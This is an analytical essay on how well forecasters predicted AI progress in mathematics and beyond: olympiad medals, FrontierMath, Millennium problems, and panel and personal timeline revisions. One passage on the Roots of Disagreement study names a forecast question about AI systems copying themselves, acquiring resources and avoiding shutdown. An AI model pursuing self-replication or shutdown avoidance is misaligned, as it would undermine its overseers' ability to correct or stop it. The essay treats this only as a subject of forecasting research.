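The organisers set the medal boundaries after marking. About half of the contestants get a medal, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so gold goes to about the top 8%. According to the IMO's *Results*, the gold boundary was 32 points in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) notes that solving four problems was enough for gold in three of the past ten years, while the other years required five. An AI system of fixed ability could therefore win gold one year and silver the next, depending on how hard the students found the problems.

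Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the first medal-level result on 25 July 2024. Two systems together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which had trained on millions of problems, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. But people had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, marked the solutions and called one of the constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

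A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, and that the olympiad's coordinators marked them. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the result surprised even many researchers inside the company.

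### The Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement

The best-documented forecast of a gold medal comes from a November 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They were looking for a question on which their views of AI progress gave different answers, and found only ones on which Yudkowsky gave the higher probability. He had no forecast that he thought very unlikely to fail and that would resolve in time to be useful.

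Christiano (2022) set out the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI system built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

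Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money and measured it in bits. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other did. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. By the figure they used, Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably not win gold, though people often remember him as having predicted it.

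Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would update, which forecasters rarely do. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, which implies he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. His current probability should also equal the average of his possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If an 8% chance of gold would add 15 points, then no gold should lower his 25% by 1.3 points, to 23.7%.

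In 2025, before that year's contest, he explained where the 8% came from in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His snap judgement had been that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He then looked at past problems and medal boundaries and raised his estimate within the same week, without any news about AI. He thought a wish to stay consistent had kept the final figure somewhat too low, but that this mattered less than the pace of public progress in mathematics, which over the previous four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

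His reasoning has proved more accurate than his numerical forecast. He thought an AI's most likely route to gold was a year with a low gold boundary, when it could win by solving geometry, inequalities and other problems that yield to mechanical methods. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), which tend to need a new idea each time. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved the algebra, number theory and geometry problems but failed both combinatorics problems. In 2025 no AI system solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem.

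Christiano's 4% forecast held up partly because he had defined "hardest" so carefully. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But his rule counted problem 3 as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024, and AlphaProof had failed to solve problem 3.

### The forecasts in order

The table gives forecasts of gold by the 2025 contest.

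| When | Who | Chance of gold by the 2025 contest | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Metaculus crowd | about 8% | 2039 |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% | none given |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | at least 16% | none given |
| February 2022 | Manifold traders, first days | 58%, then 40% | not asked |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2.3% | 2035 |
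| June to October 2022 | Experts in the persuasion tournament | 8.6% | 2030 |
| July 2024, before the silver result | Manifold traders | about 20% | not asked |
| July 2024, after the silver result | Manifold traders | 69% | not asked |
| Probably between silver and gold | Metaculus crowd | about a third | June 2026 |
| 2025, before the contest | Manifold traders | 45% | not asked |
| July 2025, after OpenAI's announcement | Manifold traders | 93% | not asked |

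After the gold results, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that superforecasters had given in the tournament. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than Christiano, the sceptic in the bet, although they had later information, since the tournament began in the month that Minerva reached 50% on the MATH benchmark. They also gave 9.3% or less to the later scores on MATH and MMLU, so their 2.3% looks like part of a general tendency to expect too little of AI in tests of knowledge and reasoning.

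The Manifold market opened with very few traders. One of them pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and remarked that the trade would mostly lock up money for years, which is one reason early prices on distant questions can stay wrong. The 20% in the table is a reconstruction. An article reporting the silver result, later retracted, raised the price by 20 points, and DeepMind's announcement raised it by 30 more. If nothing else moved the price, it had started near 20%.

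Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) sets a stricter condition than the other questions, because the system must be open source. Its median of 12 June 2026 was about 13 years earlier than the 2021 median, but we don't know when that later median was recorded, so we can't tell how much of the change followed the silver medal. The forecasters had also put a quarter of their probability before 14 March 2025. No olympiad takes place between one July and the next, so some of them were either leaving old forecasts in place or drawing a smooth curve without considering when olympiads are held.

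### Did the silver result move forecasts far enough?

DeepMind missed gold by a single point in 2024, which made its systems look closer to winning than they were. The bet allowed four and a half hours for each paper, but the systems had taken up to three days on a problem. Christiano also estimated that solving only the kinds of problems he expected machines to solve would be enough for gold in just 10–20% of years, and his expectations matched the 2024 result well. Most of the 69% probability therefore had to come from a belief that someone would build a better system within 12 months.

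Suppose an unchanged system had a 15% chance of gold in 2025 and a much improved one had an 85% chance (the second figure is invented). A 69% forecast of gold then implies a 77% chance of the improvement, and a 45% forecast implies a 43% chance. DeepMind's record supported the higher estimate. It had a far stronger Go program five months after beating Fan Hui, and it made a similar improvement to AlphaFold in two years.

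The price fell to 45% at some point in the first half of 2025. Traders had no reason to lower it just because time had passed, since only one contest remained and nothing could settle the question before it, but they did have discouraging news. Epoch AI noted just before the contest that almost nothing had come out about AlphaProof since the silver medal, even though Google could have shown it off at several other well-known competitions. No language model did well at first on the US national olympiad in March 2025. Christiano also posted strict rules for settling the bet, which excluded late attempts and systems that needed more than the allowed time.

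But in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from the same US contest. Two months later, language models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The jump to 69% seems to have been about the right size, and the retreat to 45% a modest mistake. The Brier scores are 0.10 for 69%, 0.30 for 45%, and 0.64 for the price before the silver medal. One contest can't settle this, because a hard set of problems in 2025 would have reversed the ranking. Traders were also right for partly the wrong reason. Much of the case for 69% in July 2024 rested on AlphaProof, one of the specialised formal-language provers behind the silver result, but the gold came from language models that wrote ordinary prose.

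### How much gold revealed

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, and expected this to come from "grind it out" solutions, which work through long lists of cases. Epoch gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve at least three problems, and a 5% chance that one would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

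A language model then solved problem 3. Read literally, the forecast had given this a 5% chance, so its Brier score was 0.90. Epoch AI had written beforehand that such a solution would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) came to a different view once the problems were public. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, a rating he had given only two other olympiad problems since 2000. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30. People could solve Problem 3, rated 25, by taking the obvious approach. Even a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved it given several tries.

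This argument is mostly fair. The forecast used a problem's position to estimate its difficulty, which didn't work in 2025. Epoch AI had also warned before the contest that medals were a poor measure, so it didn't invent the objection afterwards. But the outcome was more surprising than the argument implies. Before the contest, Epoch AI's best guess was that language models would solve one more problem than the two or three they could already do. They solved five, in one attempt each, without a logical gap.

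Epoch AI does credit the models for that reliability. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so a model can't learn to write one just by comparing its final answer with the correct answer. Research mathematics has the same difficulty, and this may have been the most relevant thing about the gold medals for forecasting research.

### What mathematicians expected in late 2024

Between the silver-medal and gold-medal results, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Around the same time, Epoch AI interviewed Chen and three Fields medalists (Gowers, Terence Tao and Richard Borcherds) about when AI might do mathematical research by itself.

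All four thought it possible in principle. Borcherds said it almost certainly wouldn't take a hundred years for AI to overtake human researchers, and guessed "about ten years or so". He remembered strong chess players explaining what computers would never understand about chess, and he wasn't going to repeat their mistake. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three or four years, but he could imagine full automation within a decade if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

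The interviewees were cautious partly because in many research areas only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas, so a model has little to learn from. Mathematicians also publish their successes and throw away their failed attempts, and Tao said that AI systems were bad at working out what to learn from a failed attempt. The interviewees saw possible remedies too, including training on an unlimited supply of computer-checked proofs, as AlphaProof had. Borcherds thought that AI was already close to being able to translate much of human mathematics into checkable form.

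### The FrontierMath scores

By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI then commissioned a fourth tier of problems that would be hard even for professional mathematicians. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of these in late 2025 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% the following spring. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had solved roughly 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%.

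Part of the rise from 38% to 88% came from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and scores rose across the board (Digital Applied, 2026). This was probably because some of the official answers had been wrong and models had lost points for correct ones. Scores from before and after the corrections therefore aren't comparable.

Another worry is that OpenAI has an advantage because it paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. The results give this little support. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that it couldn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had cheated.

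Forecasters had expected slower progress. In an undated reading of Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers results through the end of 2026, traders gave a 57% chance to a best score between 60% and 80% and only a 4% chance to 90% or more. Their median forecast was about 68%. This is weak evidence because the market had 33 traders and Epoch AI may not yet have corrected the test. If many official answers were wrong, even a perfect system could not have scored 98% on the old version, and the traders' range may have been sensible for that version.

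The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel appears to have done worse. The institute has regularly surveyed more than 300 specialists and 60 superforecasters since June 2025. In the first rounds, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI saturated its hardest tier about four years before that deadline.

### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

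The same panel also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the others, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

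The panel began in June 2025 and its second round covered scientific discovery, so the experts probably answered within a few weeks before or after the gold medals. Some may have known about the medals and others not. The exact timing matters less because the silver medal was a year old by then and traders already gave gold about even odds.

OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September 2026. A group of 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they give becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the work and the controversy around it.

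If the panel's 60% forecast reflected a constant yearly chance of success, that chance was about 6%, and the probability of success by September 2026 was about 7% for the typical expert. It was 12% or more for the most optimistic quarter of experts and 3% or less for the most pessimistic. Most experts probably expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved, which would make the probability by September 2026 smaller still. The first Millennium result was therefore about as improbable for the typical expert as olympiad gold had been for the experts in the 2022 tournament.

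Within weeks, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

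Forecasts made in 2026 had not caught up either.

| When | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI | AI will probably solve problems no human has solved "soon" | An AI system resolved Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026 |
| Probably autumn 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | 10% chance that someone solves another Millennium problem in 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November |
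| 2026 | Tao | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | November 2026 |

Epoch AI made the first of these forecasts in *FrontierMath*, its announcement of a new benchmark of unsolved problems. The announcement pointed to several smaller open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list that AI systems had already solved. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described the unit distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Anyone who looked at recent results instead of the fame of the remaining problems could have made a good forecast that year.

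The superforecasters' 10% was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. The word "additional" in Williams's account of the question implies that they answered after Navier–Stokes. If about three months of the year remained, 10% corresponds to a yearly chance of 34%, nearly six times the rate implied by the experts' 60% by 2040. The comparison is loose because the groups and questions differ, but it suggests a large update. The superforecasters had little reason to give a much higher probability for the Millennium problems in particular, since a problem can be famous because every known method fails on it.

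Still, the forecasters had a reason to go somewhat higher. In October OpenAI published more than 700 papers at once, with solutions or progress on hundreds of problems. A forecaster who saw this and knew that several laboratories were competing for the most prestigious results could have justified 20% or 25%. That forecast would have scored about 0.6 instead of 0.81, which is still a poor score.

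Tao's 2050 was a spoken guess with no range, and it is easy to read too much into it. In March 2026 he had said he expected a long wait because mathematicians were fairly sure the Riemann hypothesis needed a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between distant fields. Nobody knows yet whether Alpöge's proof contains either, because it is so long and rough that mathematicians will need months to extract the ideas.

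Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. If it holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within reach of human methods in 2026, and people who put it decades away had misjudged the problem's difficulty as well as AI's abilities. It also means that a few mathematicians knew something forecasters didn't, as DeepMind's engineers did before the match with Lee Sedol. The same was true of Navier–Stokes, where Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on their own proof when OpenAI announced its result.

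### Were contests good evidence about research?

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a commenter who gave gold a 30–35% chance added that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning an olympiad. This view was common and had good arguments behind it. An olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours with standard techniques, while a research problem may have no short solution and requires the mathematician to keep deciding what to try for months.

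Christiano had also written in advance that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about trends because theorem proving had no trend to extend and had attracted little investment.

He and the commenter could both be right even though forecasts of research still needed to change a lot. Suppose someone agreed with the experts in 2022 that AI had an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025. Suppose they also thought that a famous open problem had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of being solved by the end of 2026 if AI won gold, and almost no chance otherwise. Their probability of such a breakthrough in 2022 was then about 2%. On the day of the gold medals it should have risen tenfold to 20%, although the medals were no evidence about whether that 20% estimate was right in the first place.

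Evidence on that figure had to come from tests closer to research. The Tier 4 scores provided some between late 2025 and June 2026, even allowing for the repairs, and the unit distance result in May provided more. Forecasters should have followed these results after July 2025. Epoch AI's verdict on the olympiad was correct, but it covered only five problems and did not show that mathematical progress as a whole had been ordinary that summer.

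The mathematicians' reasons for caution mattered less than they expected, partly because of scale. Tao's complaint that AI systems learn little from a failed attempt is less serious when 10,000 agents can make attempts at once. Proof-checkers also help, because a system working in Lean can check each step for errors without a supervisor. Tao had made quick progress conditional on an enormous investment, and something like that investment was made. His forecast about unassisted research is harder to score. People at OpenAI directed the agents that solved Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Both cases are close to the human–AI collaboration that Tao and Borcherds had expected to come before unassisted research.

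Famous results also give a lopsided picture of what AI could do in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in October that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that the model had solved or made progress on 372 of them, or 9%. A forecaster who had given every problem a 10% chance would have been almost right overall, but would have had a poor Brier score of 0.81 on each success that made the news.

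## Forecasters who were asked again or published their revisions

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The 2023 survey had put it in 2050. Both dates were far too late. We can't tell whether any researcher changed their mind between the surveys, because different people answered each time and the two figures may have been averaged differently.

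Asking the same people the same question twice removes most of this doubt and makes small changes easier to detect. If two separate groups of *n* people answer, and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the change between the groups is σ√(2/*n*). If the same *n* people answer both times, and their two answers have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.8, a survey that used new respondents each time would need five times as many people per round to be equally precise.

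Asking the same people repeatedly still has weaknesses. People drop out, and those who keep answering questions about AI every month may be unusually interested in the subject and probably follow the news more closely than their colleagues do. They may also remember their last answer and stick to it.

### Nine months on one panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also made the Millennium Prize forecasts, answers questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts. LEAP uses "expert" broadly, and the 277 who answered in *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters and a large sample of the US public.

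In the summer of 2025 the panel estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist gave a probability for each level, from which an expected level can be calculated. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

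| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity. Most individuals moved little. After nine months, 74% were within one level of their first answer, 15% had risen by more than that and 11% had fallen by more. The larger changes went in both directions although participants had lived through the same news, and some of that movement is probably noise from people thinking the question through afresh.

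The average changes look real, though. If individual changes follow a bell curve, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With around 200 experts, the standard error of the mean change would be about 0.06, so the change of 0.20 is roughly three standard errors. The superforecasters' change is also about three standard errors, because their standard error is larger with fewer people.

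The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 over nine months. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, four months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer on AI risk. The nine months of news seems to have brought them closer than argument did, on a question where the evidence was more relevant.

### Was that enough movement?

The experts' revision at first looks too small. Language models won olympiad gold in July 2025, around the time of the first answers, and the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier nearly tripled between late 2025 and spring 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

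But people who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity were expecting a lot of progress, so only progress beyond that should have raised their forecasts, and the evidence from this period was mixed. Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts of short timelines spread through the field in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that opinion shifted back in the second half of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, follow AI progress more closely than almost anyone. Over roughly the same nine months, Kokotajlo's median date for general AI ended up about half a year earlier, and Lifland's ended up unchanged. By that standard, a modest upward move is reasonable.

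The superforecasters' larger revision is harder to defend, since it mostly took them to where the experts had been a year before. This is consistent with catching up, but it could also happen if the news was more surprising to people who had expected less.

### Two forecasts that don't fit together

The outcome of another question in the same survey became clear much sooner. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) and 3 hours (the public).

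On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had passed the public's median forecast and almost reached those of the two specialist groups, with more than seven months of the year left.

Forecasters could have partly anticipated this. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5 months. Those rates give 6.4 and 5.5 hours. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6. The typical panelist seems to have trusted the slower, longer-run trend, or to have chosen a forecast between the slower and faster trends.

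The median expert predicted that a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success in 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' own 3.4-hour forecast, which implies a pace that would bring the record to eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require a sharp slowdown from January 2027, to one doubling about every three years. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Some people may have expected a slowdown, or thought that METR would run out of tasks long enough for its measurements. I suspect that most answered the two questions separately, much as the surveyed researchers did with tasks and occupations. A single wave of a panel is as prone to this inconsistency as any other survey.

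### Objections to the questions

One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the predicted share of the panel can differ from the probability, since someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress but thinks only 60% of the panel will recognise it should answer 60%. According to one critic's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" rapid progress fits best.

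Another objection was that the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. There was no slower option. A co-author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow description had already come true. What AI can do in late 2026 has weakened the objection for programming, but less so for the household robots in the description.

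A flaw in a question's wording matters less when the same people answer the question again, because it affects both answers. It matters more when someone quotes a single answer, such as the panel's median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals. That date assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. It also depends on most panelists agreeing that the AI has arrived. Without the first assumption, the date for a 50% chance is nearer 2057 (with it, the experts' date for a 75% chance was 2065).

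Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticises the summary of a later wave. ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human mark by 2028, sooner than experts (2030) or the public (2033), and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. But many of them had written that the test favoured machines, because it has a lot of questions about weather, sport and finance, and because so many systems enter that one may pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but it makes a fair point that forecasters can expect AI to pass a benchmark early and still have a low opinion of the benchmark.

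All three dates were too late. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters had equalled or beaten the best humans on ForecastBench by November 2026.

The later waves don't yet include a second repeated question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, on catastrophes and cybercrime. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, held in June and July 2026, on health and wealth. In the tenth wave, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. These conditional forecasts in effect commit the experts to how they should update once they know how fast AI progressed.

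### What people say would change their minds

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. It lets researchers ask for an update before the evidence exists. It is hard to score because the assumed event either happens or doesn't, and a forecast for the other case can't be checked.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) studied 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants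 expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point.

The participants predicted that they would go on disagreeing, and during the study they did. If their stated updates are honest, no likely news this decade will settle the argument, and events before 2030 can hardly test these forecasts.

A pilot by METR and the institute in 2025 chose a question closer to the evidence. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Precisely, some two-year period before 2029 would have to contain as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. (Effective compute combines larger computers with better algorithms, by asking how much more computing the old methods would have needed to match the new model.)

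| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters would more than double their estimate, which would almost close the gap. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

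A forecaster who would raise a probability on seeing a result should also lower it on not seeing that result. Someone who would go from 8% to 18% can't consistently give the result more than a 44% chance (8 divided by 18). If they give it a 30% chance, not seeing it should lower their forecast to 3.7%. METR doesn't report whether the participants considered this downward update. The medians are also fragile because they come from only eight and ten people, whose answers sometimes differed by factors of hundreds.

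Nobody has published a second round with these 18 people, so we don't know whether they would do what they said. The best evidence on actual revisions comes from forecasters who have for years published their dates and the reasons for them.

### Cotra's two reports

Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the charity that commissioned the Metaculus tournament on AI progress. In 2020 she circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, on when AI would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons that ranged from a human lifetime of learning to all of evolution. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her median estimate was 2052.

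In 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Most of the reasons she gave were changes to her argument rather than surprise at new models such as PaLM and Minerva, which had come out since her earlier forecast. She lowered the bar to AI that could take over AI research. She had become less convinced that training would require long and expensive tasks. She also allowed for AI attracting more money and speeding up research before it reached that bar.

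The evidence played a smaller part. Cotra hadn't closely followed what particular models could do, because her method started from brains rather than benchmarks. She knew that scores had risen faster than forecasters expected and thought this should shorten her estimate somewhat, but said she was unsure by how much. In a public discussion in November 2023, she put the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs about 13 years away, in 2036. That forecast has a different target from her 2040 one, so the four-year difference isn't necessarily a revision.

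### Two forecasters over six years

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a longer record of revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects their median dates for general AI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 row is calculated by subtracting the year and a half by which they said their dates had moved earlier.

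| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record | none |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record | none |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland distrusted short forecasts from people drawn to AI safety |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably GPT-4, and absorbing Cotra's update |
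| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had shorter forecasts |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the group's model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The group's analysis and finished models |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
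| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: mainly a new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The early figures are rough because Kokotajlo's 2050 is a guess based on a 40% chance by 2040, and his 2030 referred to a "point of no return" that might come before general AI. Still, his forecast moved about 20 years earlier in 2020, as the Metaculus crowd's did after GPT-3. He kept his shorter timeline after the crowd returned to a longer one.

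Lifland's forecast moved earlier with every revision from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in total. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that he was updating too little, and two of his reasons support this. He had been discounting forecasts of short timelines because of who made them, and in 2024 he was partly catching up with other people's views. Catching up in this way also carries a risk, because forecasters who adjust towards one another may count the same evidence several times.

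From April 2025 the group's forecast dates moved later. It had just published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, but its members' medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspaper articles compared the old most likely year with a new median or a new model output, so they overstated the change. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half.

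### New evidence or a repaired model?

Todd's explanation of his own mistakes illustrates the difference. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% a year earlier. One cause was that he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the old one. Later results resolved that uncertainty. The other cause was that he misread how scores grow. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% takes the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected that mistake without any new information.

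The rule that a rational forecaster's expected change is zero applies to the first kind of revision. It assumes a forecaster who doesn't make mistakes in reasoning, so it is little help in judging the second kind, which repairs such mistakes. A long run of repairs in one direction would still be suspicious, because it would suggest a bias in how the forecaster builds models.

The AI Futures Project's revisions mix repairs to its model with responses to new evidence. Its new model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed less speedup from AI that can do only some of the work (AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)). That change was mostly a repair, though some evidence supported it, including the trial of programmers.

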